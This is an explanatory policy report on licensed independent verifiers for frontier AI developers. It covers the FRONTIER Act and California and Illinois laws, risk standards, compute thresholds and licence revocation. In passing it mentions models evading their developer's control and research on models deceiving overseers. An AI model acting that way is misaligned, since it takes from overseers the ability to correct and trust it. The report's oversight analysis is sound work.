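# Licensed independent verifiers for frontier AI developers: licensing, pay, incentives and referral for enforcement

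## What independent verification organisations are and where the law stands

An independent verification organisation, or verifier, is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess how well an AI developer manages the most serious risks from its models. American statutes and bills abbreviate the name to IVO. California created a scheme for verifiers in September 2026 that is optional for developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require the largest developers to retain a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would have a right to see the developer's records and a duty to alert the government to imminent danger.

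### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it more precisely as a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion). A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data and designed for general output, and that people can adapt to many different tasks. A frontier developer is any entity that has trained a frontier model or begun to. Only "very large" frontier developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a verifier.

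The verifier is concerned with catastrophic risk, which the bill defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving someone help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased hiring software and chatbots that harm children one at a time, however many people they hurt in total.

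### What a verifier does

Under the bill, a developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out its protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. The verifier examines the framework and the developer's practices under it, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and judges whether they are good enough. At least every six months, it sends a report with any recommended corrections to the developer and, at the same time, to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an office the bill would create to license and oversee verifiers. State attorneys general who opt in may also receive the reports. If the verifier determines that a model poses a present or impending catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the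 model.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, while an adequacy assessment evaluates whether the framework and the developer's practices are enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. California's transparency law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and xAI complies with a bare document that describes its practices in general terms. A compliance audit would be easy for a company in that position to pass, because it has promised so little. The bill requires large developers to hire a competent third party for a compliance audit every year, and very large ones to also retain a licensed verifier for continuing adequacy assessments.

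A verifier's role differs from that of a government inspector or a company's own safety team. A government inspector is a public employee who carries the state's powers, while a verifier cannot fine a developer or halt a model. Under the bill, only a court action by the Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general can lead to a fine, and only the Secretary can issue an emergency order. A company's safety team runs the tests, helps write the framework and answers to the managers who decide when to release a model. The verifier judges the team's work and how the managers use it.

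The existing role most like a verifier's is that of an evaluator working under contract, such as METR, which measures how long and difficult a task an AI model can complete alone, or Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who oversee them. The developer invites the evaluator in, agrees with it what it may test and publish, and can decline to invite it again. A verifier would have a statutory right of access, and its report would reach the government even if the developer disliked the findings. But the developer would still choose which licensed verifier to hire, so the verifier would partly depend on its client, as a contractor does. The FRONTIER Act would also let a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment to a specialist organisation while remaining fully responsible for the result. METR or Apollo Research could do this work, under the same obligations as the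 verifier.

### From regulatory markets to a bill in Congress

The scheme comes from a proposal for "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published in 2023 and have since updated. They argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody outside. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, licenses private regulators that can show they will deliver it, and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. Officials supervise the private regulators, which compete to find better methods.

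If a government can tell a good private regulator from a bad one, and will withdraw the bad one's licence, competition among regulators rewards better and cheaper methods. Otherwise, companies will prefer whichever regulator demands the least of them.

Fathom, a nonprofit, turned the idea into a legislative campaign and, by its own account, has worked with policymakers across the country to put it into practice. When the FRONTIER Act appeared, Fathom (2026) praised it for setting one public standard and licensing competing organisations to apply it, without fixing a single testing method in statute. Under the bill, an applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. Fathom's approval is unsurprising because it advocates for this model, but it stated one reservation. It wants the government to have a fuller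 range of tools for pressing a company to close gaps early, before a catastrophe is imminent.

The idea reached Congress on 4 June 2026 in the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had long wanted federal law to replace state AI laws, and Trahan wanted more oversight. According to Bullock, she was motivated by Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyber operations. The argument for a statute grew stronger on 12 June, when the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objected that officials had to improvise with powers that nobody had designed for AI and gave the company no due process,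 though he did not claim to know whether the decision was wise.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, verifiers would have assessed both compliance and the adequacy of precautions at every developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, would have licensed the verifiers. Bullock noted that the government could penalise a developer for failing to hire a verifier or for denying it records, but that the draft left unclear what would happen if the verifier found the developer's precautions inadequate.

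The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which the sponsors introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill moves licensing to the new Under Secretary and reserves verifiers for the very largest developers. It partly closes the gap Bullock found, because it requires a verifier to refer an imminent danger to an official with power to act on it. For lesser dangers, the verifier recommends corrections and gives an opinion on the developer's response, which is why Fathom still wants more. The sponsors also dropped the draft's section protecting whistleblowers,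 and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting a violation (ARI, *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*).

### What is in force and what is proposed

No enacted state law yet requires a developer to hire a verifier. California has come closest to establishing independent verification organisations (IVOs). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and Mondaq, which republishes law firms' briefings, describes the result as the country's first regulatory framework for AI auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets those who qualify seek voluntary designation as an IVO. SB 813 also gives developers a legal incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit under SB 813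 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, though nobody knows yet how much weight a court will give it.

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, of 18 September, brought forward some of the deadlines for both laws. It also gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to work with national experts and send the governor recommendations on placing verifiers on site at frontier companies and having them check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The agency was also to consider a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

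Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, but it does not require the auditors to be licensed. Auditors must show "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but Bullock points out that the law gives no state agency explicit power to make rules defining those terms. He expects auditors, whom the developers pay, to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, restrained only by the distant threat of a lawsuit. This prediction is untested because the audits have not begun. It also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act, which appeared after Bullock wrote. That bill's annual compliance audit uses almost the same wording and does not require licensed auditors either. However, the bill forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and it bans any payment that depends on the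 audit's result.

New York has two verifier bills, S10373 in the Senate and A11636 in the Assembly. The only federal instrument agreed so far is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which is voluntary.

| Measure | Standing in early December 2026 | Outside review of developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria for verifiers due by 1 May 2027 | Optional, by a state-designated verifier |
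| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory for auditors from 1 January 2029 | Optional for developers |
| California Executive Order N-9-26 | Issued 18 September 2026 | Study of on-site verifiers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| New York S10373 and A11636 | Bills | Would provide for verifiers |
| White House accord | Agreed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary |
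| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026; Trahan is revising it | Annual compliance audit for large developers; licensed verifier as well for very large ones |

### The dispute over state law

The most heated argument about the draft and the bill is over pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not", Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Many state legislators fear that Congress would restrict what they can do and then fail to keep up. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the GAAIA draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His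 AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The draft would have displaced, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock expected courts to apply that phrase to any law whose main effect was to regulate development, whatever its wording. The draft would then have displaced measures unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as California's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data. He judged the draft "net-negative" even though he called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but he added that replacing only the state laws on the same subject would be a very reasonable compromise. Section 9 of the bill comes close to that. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it bars new state obligations on developers in three fields (catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and verification, and incident reporting)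 but exempts laws protecting minors, laws of general application and rules on how people use AI. Within a week, Bullock called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in a comment published in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, though he still saw flaws. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute also saw flaws, and asked in the same release that state laws stand until their federal replacements are ready. The timetable lends some support to that request, because no developer would have to retain a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client.

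### The FRONTIER Act in December 2026

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. In September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

The November elections changed the bargain behind the bill. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January, and Trahan began to rewrite the text. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version with "floor" pre-emption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text was still unreleased. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without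 Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. By that account, the new version would also widen the duty to report incidents and require developers to disclose any work on recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build their own successors with few people involved) and submit it to audit. A floor would meet the states' main objection but sacrifice the uniformity that industry wanted. Someone would also have to decide whether each state law is "more protective", a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised.

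Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft bill that competes with Trahan's. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes outside evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by the newsletter writer thezvi, includes Bullock's assessment. Bullock thought the draft reasonable, and better than the FRONTIER Act on auditors' access to information, but much weaker on rulemaking and the power to stop a model. He acknowledged that someone who distrusts the executive branch might want those two powers weaker, since a president could abuse them against a company he disliked. Thezvi was more critical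 and saw the draft as Anthropic protecting itself from enforcement.

If the present Congress does not pass Trahan's bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and she would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House. At the panel on 1 December, Schruers expected some federal progress. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect a president to sign one in that time. Until Trahan releases her new text, the version of 23 July remains the only complete draft of the FRONTIER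 Act's scheme for licensed verifiers.

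## Choosing what the verifier must judge and which developers it covers

Anyone writing a verification law has to decide whether the outside reviewer judges compliance or adequacy, because judging adequacy takes much more work. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two tasks to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student has written a complete answer to the prompt, but judging whether the arguments are sound is laborious.

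### Who answers which question

Under Section 4 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an annual auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework, describes any material deviation and the reason for it, and assesses the company's internal controls. Under Section 5, the licensed verifier judges whether the developer's measures are adequate, examining its framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to the risks it finds. The verifier must cover models that the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

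The bill doesn't cleanly divide the work between the verifier and the compliance auditor. A very large developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's view on whether the company conformed to its framework, but the bill doesn't list conformance among the required contents of the verifier's report. The compliance auditor will have already judged conformance, and neither section has a rule for when the two disagree.

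A compliance audit is more useful when the framework must meet minimum requirements. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue them, and section 4 lists topics that every framework must address, such as the developer's risk thresholds and how it decides whether to deploy a model. But the list mostly requires the developer to explain its methods. Unless the regulations require more, a developer could set its thresholds so high that no model reached them, follow that framework fully and pass the audit.

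Illinois chose to have auditors judge only compliance. According to the law firm Cooley, the annual auditor under SB 315 evaluates whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, identifies material deviations from its requirements and recommends improvements. Since the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the auditor must check that too. Cooley also tells clients to expect AI audits to verify the "actual effectiveness" of their safeguards. Some auditors may do so, but Cooley's summary of the Act mentions no requirement to judge whether the framework is good enough.

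### The benefit-against-risk standard

A verifier that judges whether risk mitigation is adequate needs a standard to judge it against. The bill defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The definition applies to any frontier model used or available in interstate or foreign commerce.

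The natural reading of the bill is a comparison of expected values, though the bill gives no formula. The mitigation is acceptable when the expected benefit B is greater than p × L, where p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits in a year, and the catastrophe in question is an engineered pandemic that kills a million people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion. All these figures are invented.

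| Estimated chance of the pandemic within the year | Expected loss | Expected benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Acceptable |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $20 billion | Acceptable |
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $20 billion | Not acceptable |

If the probability is 1 in 1,000, the benefits are twice the expected loss, but if it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is five times the benefits. The two are equal at 1 in 500, and nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to tell whether the true probability is higher or lower. Two careful verifiers could easily make estimates that differ by a factor of ten and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

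The standard is also lenient about harms that are certain. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries. At $10 million a life, 51 deaths are a loss of $510 million, so a model with $20 billion of benefits would pass even if the deaths were certain. The verifier would also have no duty to refer the imminent danger, because that duty applies only to a model that fails the standard.

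The standard can also fail to require safeguards that are worth far more than they cost. In the middle row of the table, suppose that a $50 million safeguard would cut the chance of a pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, reducing the expected loss by $9 billion. The verifier would not have to recommend it, because the model already passes without it and the bill tells the verifier to recommend the corrections "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation. The standard could fix this by also requiring every safeguard worth more than its cost.

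### Who supplies the estimates

The developer knows more than anyone about the benefits and risks being compared, and it gains from a high estimate of the benefits and a low estimate of the risks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that details about the technology's risks have come primarily from AI companies. It also describes a partial exception, in which Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, but he accepted that Anthropic's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check.

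The METR review suggests that outsiders with enough access can form their own view of a developer, and the bill would give verifiers a legal right to that access. But METR was measuring the pace of development, for which Anthropic had records, whereas no company has records that show the probability of a catastrophe. To estimate benefits, a verifier would probably start from the developer's own forecasts of sales and use, since an organisation that is good at testing models for weapons knowledge may have no economists.

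The Under Secretary could reduce the developer's influence by using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments. The regulations could set the value of a life and the method of counting benefits, and could require each verifier to report the probability at which its verdict would change. In the example, the verifier would have to state that the model passes only if the chance of a pandemic is below 1 in 500, and give its evidence that it is. Officials and rival experts could then concentrate on that one number.

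### Absolute limits as an alternative

An absolute limit leaves out benefits. It can be a number, such as a chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 a year that a model contributes to a million deaths. The verifier then doesn't have to weigh sales forecasts, but it still has to estimate the probability, and a tenfold error in that estimate can reverse the verdict.

A limit on capabilities avoids that difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in a technical report that some developers' frameworks name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One is the ability to help people with only basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can test for this by asking novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and measuring how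 much the model raises their success rate.

Capability limits have drawbacks too. A strict limit could block a model whose medical benefits far exceed its dangers, someone has to choose where to set the limit, and the verifier must still judge whether safeguards are "sufficient". But the verifier can base that judgement on things it can examine, such as how often attackers get past a filter. A designer would do better to make capability limits the main test and compare benefits and risks only in cases the limits don't cover. Congress would probably have to write this into the bill, because a regulation that failed a model whose benefits outweighed its risks would contradict the bill's definition.

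### Three tiers of developer

The bill places more duties on larger developers. Any company that has trained or begun training a frontier model must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each frontier model it releases. It becomes a "large" frontier developer once it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A large developer must also publish a framework, undergo the annual compliance audit and send the government regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. It becomes "very large" at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and then also needs a licensed verifier. The test applies again on the first day of each month and includes the revenue and spending of the company's affiliates.

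The companies in this table are invented.

| Company | Largest training run (operations) | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Position under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10^26 | $30 million | $700 million | Frontier developer: incident and model reports |
| Birch | 4 × 10^26 | $900 million | $3 billion | Large: compliance audit as well |
| Cedar | 8 × 10^26 | $12 billion | $40 billion | Very large: licensed verifier as well |
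| Elm | 8 × 10^26 | None | $15 billion | Frontier developer only |
| Hazel | 9 × 10^25 | $12 billion | $40 billion | Outside the bill |

King worries about companies like Elm because a research venture can spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything. The bill requires a verifier only for companies that meet both the revenue and spending tests, so Elm would not need one. The bill exempts Elm from more than King's objection suggests, because the "large" tier also requires both revenue and spending. Elm therefore falls to the bottom tier and owes neither a framework nor an audit. A company must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, so Elm could use a very capable model internally and report nothing unless it had a critical safety incident. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against Elm, but no auditor or verifier would be inside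 the company to give warning.

King would place a developer in the top tier if it met either test. Anthropic's framework for legislation, published in June, also requires only one of two tests, at a lower level. As Baker Botts describes it, a company that trains very large models would be covered if its yearly revenue from AI exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. But the FRONTIER Act counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI, so if revenue alone were enough, a large retailer that trained one frontier model for its own use would need a verifier. Letting spending alone qualify a company, in both upper tiers, would cover Elm but not the retailer.

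The spending test is a low bar for the leading companies. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The bill's definition of development spending may exclude the part of that money that presumably pays for serving customers, but the test covers twelve quarters.

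### A compute threshold that can only rise

Hazel has the same revenue and spending as Cedar but falls outside the bill because it trains its models more efficiently. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set the compute threshold at a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, since developers need less computation each year to reach the same capability, but the Under Secretary can only raise it. King objects to this as well and asks Congress to let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold.

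*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast efficiency improves, all between about three and four times a year. They don't all measure the same thing; one is inferred from falling prices. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations with about 3 × 10^25 a year later and 1 × 10^25 the year after that.

Evidence that this has already happened came on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes his remark that many of the models "used considerably less" and reports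 a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after initial training in which a model learns from rewards. The bill counts reinforcement learning too, so Anthropic's figure and the statutory one are comparable. The company had once expected to outgrow the threshold. Early in 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger. Mollick reported this in a note added to one of his articles, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the note on his blog.

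The effect on coverage depends on whether Anthropic has at least one model above the threshold, which it probably does. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above it. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer and, with its revenue and spending, a very large one, so it would still have to retain a verifier. But the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, and the framework, model reports and emergency orders apply only to those models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside them. The verifier would see how the company governs itself, but it would have no duty to judge the safeguards on those Claude models, even the ones that set new records.

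A company with every model below the threshold would have no duties, whatever it earned or spent. A leading developer could end up in that position by training more efficiently, without trying to evade the bill. A developer could also stay below the threshold deliberately by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, since the bill counts compute used on the model and its predecessors but doesn't mention the model that supplied the training data. Illinois uses the same 10^26 figure, so its audits would have the same gap.

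### Thresholds based on capability

King's preferred remedy is to let a model qualify by its test results as well as by compute. The Commerce Department would designate and update a set of rigorous benchmarks, and a model that scored high enough on any one of them would count as a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* already provides a general measure by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, and Anthropic keeps an internal version.

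Another possible measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower values meaning better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. OpenAI saw powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below a certain level. Pachocki meant the measure for voluntary limits, but legislators might be tempted to use it to decide which developers a law covers.

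Kaplan's data are a reason not to borrow the perplexity threshold. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical results in initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in initial training but scored 137 to o3's 149. A threshold based on perplexity could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model.

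Tests of the finished model avoid that error but have other problems. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it learns a model's capabilities only during or after training, when the model may already be in use inside the company. Someone also has to run the tests, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold has a reason not to look hard for its model's best performance. A high score on a general index also doesn't establish that a model can help build a weapon.

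Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, proposed regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models, which would avoid most of these problems. They warned that criteria such as training compute may quickly go out of date and that a regulator may struggle to update them. They also pointed out that a system's dangers increasingly come from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, which a count of training operations doesn't measure. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach with its financial tests, but they apply only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold.

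The simplest fix is to remove that precondition for the biggest spenders. Any company that develops foundation models and spends $10 billion on AI over 36 months would need a verifier, which would assess the company's most capable models whatever their training compute. The scheme would then cover both Elm and Hazel. A company that spends far less could still reach dangerous capabilities by copying last year's methods. For such companies, Commerce would need King's benchmarks, and the government or a licensed verifier would run the tests.

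## Granting, supervising and revoking a verifier's licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the government would have almost no way to penalise a careless verifier except by taking away its licence. Section 5 sets fines for developers but none for verifiers. It also shields a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Ordinary criminal law on lying to federal officials would still apply.

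### Applying for a federal licence

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules, including time to publish a draft and consider public comments. An applicant then submits a plan that sets out the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods the applicant will use to judge a developer, and how it will keep them up to date as models and companies change. The plan also explains how the applicant will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer carries it out. It names any subcontractors and gives the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the work. For biological weapons, a plan might describe an experiment with novices, the rise in their success rate that would lead the verifier to recommend stronger safeguards, how soon the verifier would repeat the experiment, and the virologists who would run it.

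Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The bill doesn't define independence, and the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models gained it by working with the developers. A strict reading could therefore exclude nearly every competent applicant, while a loose one would admit firms whose staff hope to work for a developer next. The regulations will have to specify which shareholdings, past jobs and sources of income disqualify an applicant. The bill requires the regulations to make verifiers report their funding and revenue and audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest.

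The Under Secretary must also find that "every element" of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the verifier assesses achieve acceptable risk mitigation. No plan could meet this requirement if it were read literally, because a verifier can recommend corrections but can't force a developer to make them. The Under Secretary would probably ask instead whether the plan would expose inadequate mitigation and lead to sound recommendations. Congress could avoid a lawsuit over the point by writing that test into the bill.

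Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel of biologists, unlike a general official, could tell whether the experiment with novices would detect a dangerous model. The panels would have no veto, and the bill leaves their membership to the regulations. Some of the best-qualified people will have worked for developers or the applicants, so the panels need their own conflict-of-interest rules.

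### Revocation and its exception

The regulations must require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The verifier's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
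- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5.

The regulations can add other grounds for revocation. The last ground on the list has no threshold of seriousness, so a verifier could lose its licence for filing a report a day late. General federal administrative law reduces this risk, because an agency must usually give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking. The grounds on plans and obsolete methods can also conflict. A verifier that keeps to an old plan may end up using obsolete methods, but adopting a better test means departing from the plan the Under Secretary approved. That departure isn't a ground for revocation if it doesn't impair the verifier's work, but a quick procedure for amending plans would remove the doubt.

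The ground concerning failed models has an exception. The verifier keeps its licence if it can show that it identified the failure in an assessment report or supplemental report and recommended adequate corrective actions. It must also show that the failure happened because the developer didn't carry out those actions, and not because of any deficiency in the verifier's work.

Suppose a model's filter against requests for help with biological weapons turns out to be inadequate. The cases in this table are invented.

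| What the verifier did | What the developer did | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix | Ignored the recommendation | Keeps it |
| Reported the weakness but recommended too weak a fix | Made the fix in full | Loses it |
| Raised the weakness in a meeting but left it out of its reports | Ignored the warning | Loses it |
| Tested carefully but missed the weakness | Had no recommendation to act on | Loses it |

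The careful verifier in the last row loses its licence because the exception has no defence of reasonable care. A lesser penalty would suit that case better, such as a ban on taking new clients until the verifier repairs its methods. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when a verifier must take corrective action or lose its licence. Those rules may allow lesser penalties on other grounds, but the bill makes revocation mandatory on this one.

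The bill also doesn't define "verified". If the word covers every model a verifier has assessed, a verifier could lose its licence for finding a weakness on its first visit, even if the developer fixed it within a week. The model would have failed to meet the standard, and the exception for ignored recommendations wouldn't apply because the developer hadn't ignored any. Defining "verified" to cover only models whose safeguards the verifier has accepted would avoid this problem. The exception would then protect a verifier that reported a weakness and accepted the developer's promise to fix it, if the developer broke that promise. Congress should write this narrower meaning into the bill.

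### California's two tiers

California has two tiers, and only registration under AB 1405 is compulsory. It applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

| | AB 1405 registration | SB 813 designation | FRONTIER Act licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant provides | Contact details, services, certifications, the laws it audits under and a standard operating procedure | Evidence of expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing metrics and methods | Evidence of independence and a full assessment plan |
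| Continuing disclosure | Update within 90 days of a material change | Annual report on methods, governance and funding | Reports on funding and revenue; self-audits of staff |
| How an auditor or verifier loses its status | Removal from the registry for a confirmed violation | Suspension or termination, under procedures still to come | Revocation on the grounds listed in the regulations |

Mondaq mentions no test of competence for registration, so customers could use the registry to identify an auditor but not to judge its skill. The independence rules are more specific than anything in the federal bill. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the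 client for the subject of the audit. Mondaq lists no matching rule for people who leave an auditor to join a developer, although staff hoping for such a job have a reason to be lenient with the developer.

Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, twice as long as the FRONTIER Act requires. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules, and the state's Board of Accountancy coordinates enforcement against them. This spares accounting firms some duplicate rules, but an accountancy licence is no evidence that its holder can test a model for dangerous capabilities.

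The legislature had considered a stronger form of designation. Earlier versions of the bill, as digested in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms, after reviewing their plans for reducing specific risks such as cyberattacks and malign persuasion. A later version would have given this task to a new standards commission. The enacted law instead requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups and develop the criteria.

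It gave the agency until 1 January 2028. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought that forward to 1 May 2027 and set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the registry work. Auditors will then have 13 months to register before unregistered audits become illegal. Mondaq describes designation as a tier on top of registration, so if the agency requires verifiers to register first, it may have to open the registry early or leave applicants waiting for most of 2027.

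### The recommendations of November 2026

On 16 November, the Government Operations Agency delivered the recommendations the order had requested, in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the four outside experts the agency consulted. One was Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the original proposal for regulatory markets. The others were Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, who both held technology posts in the White House, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the US AI Safety Institute.

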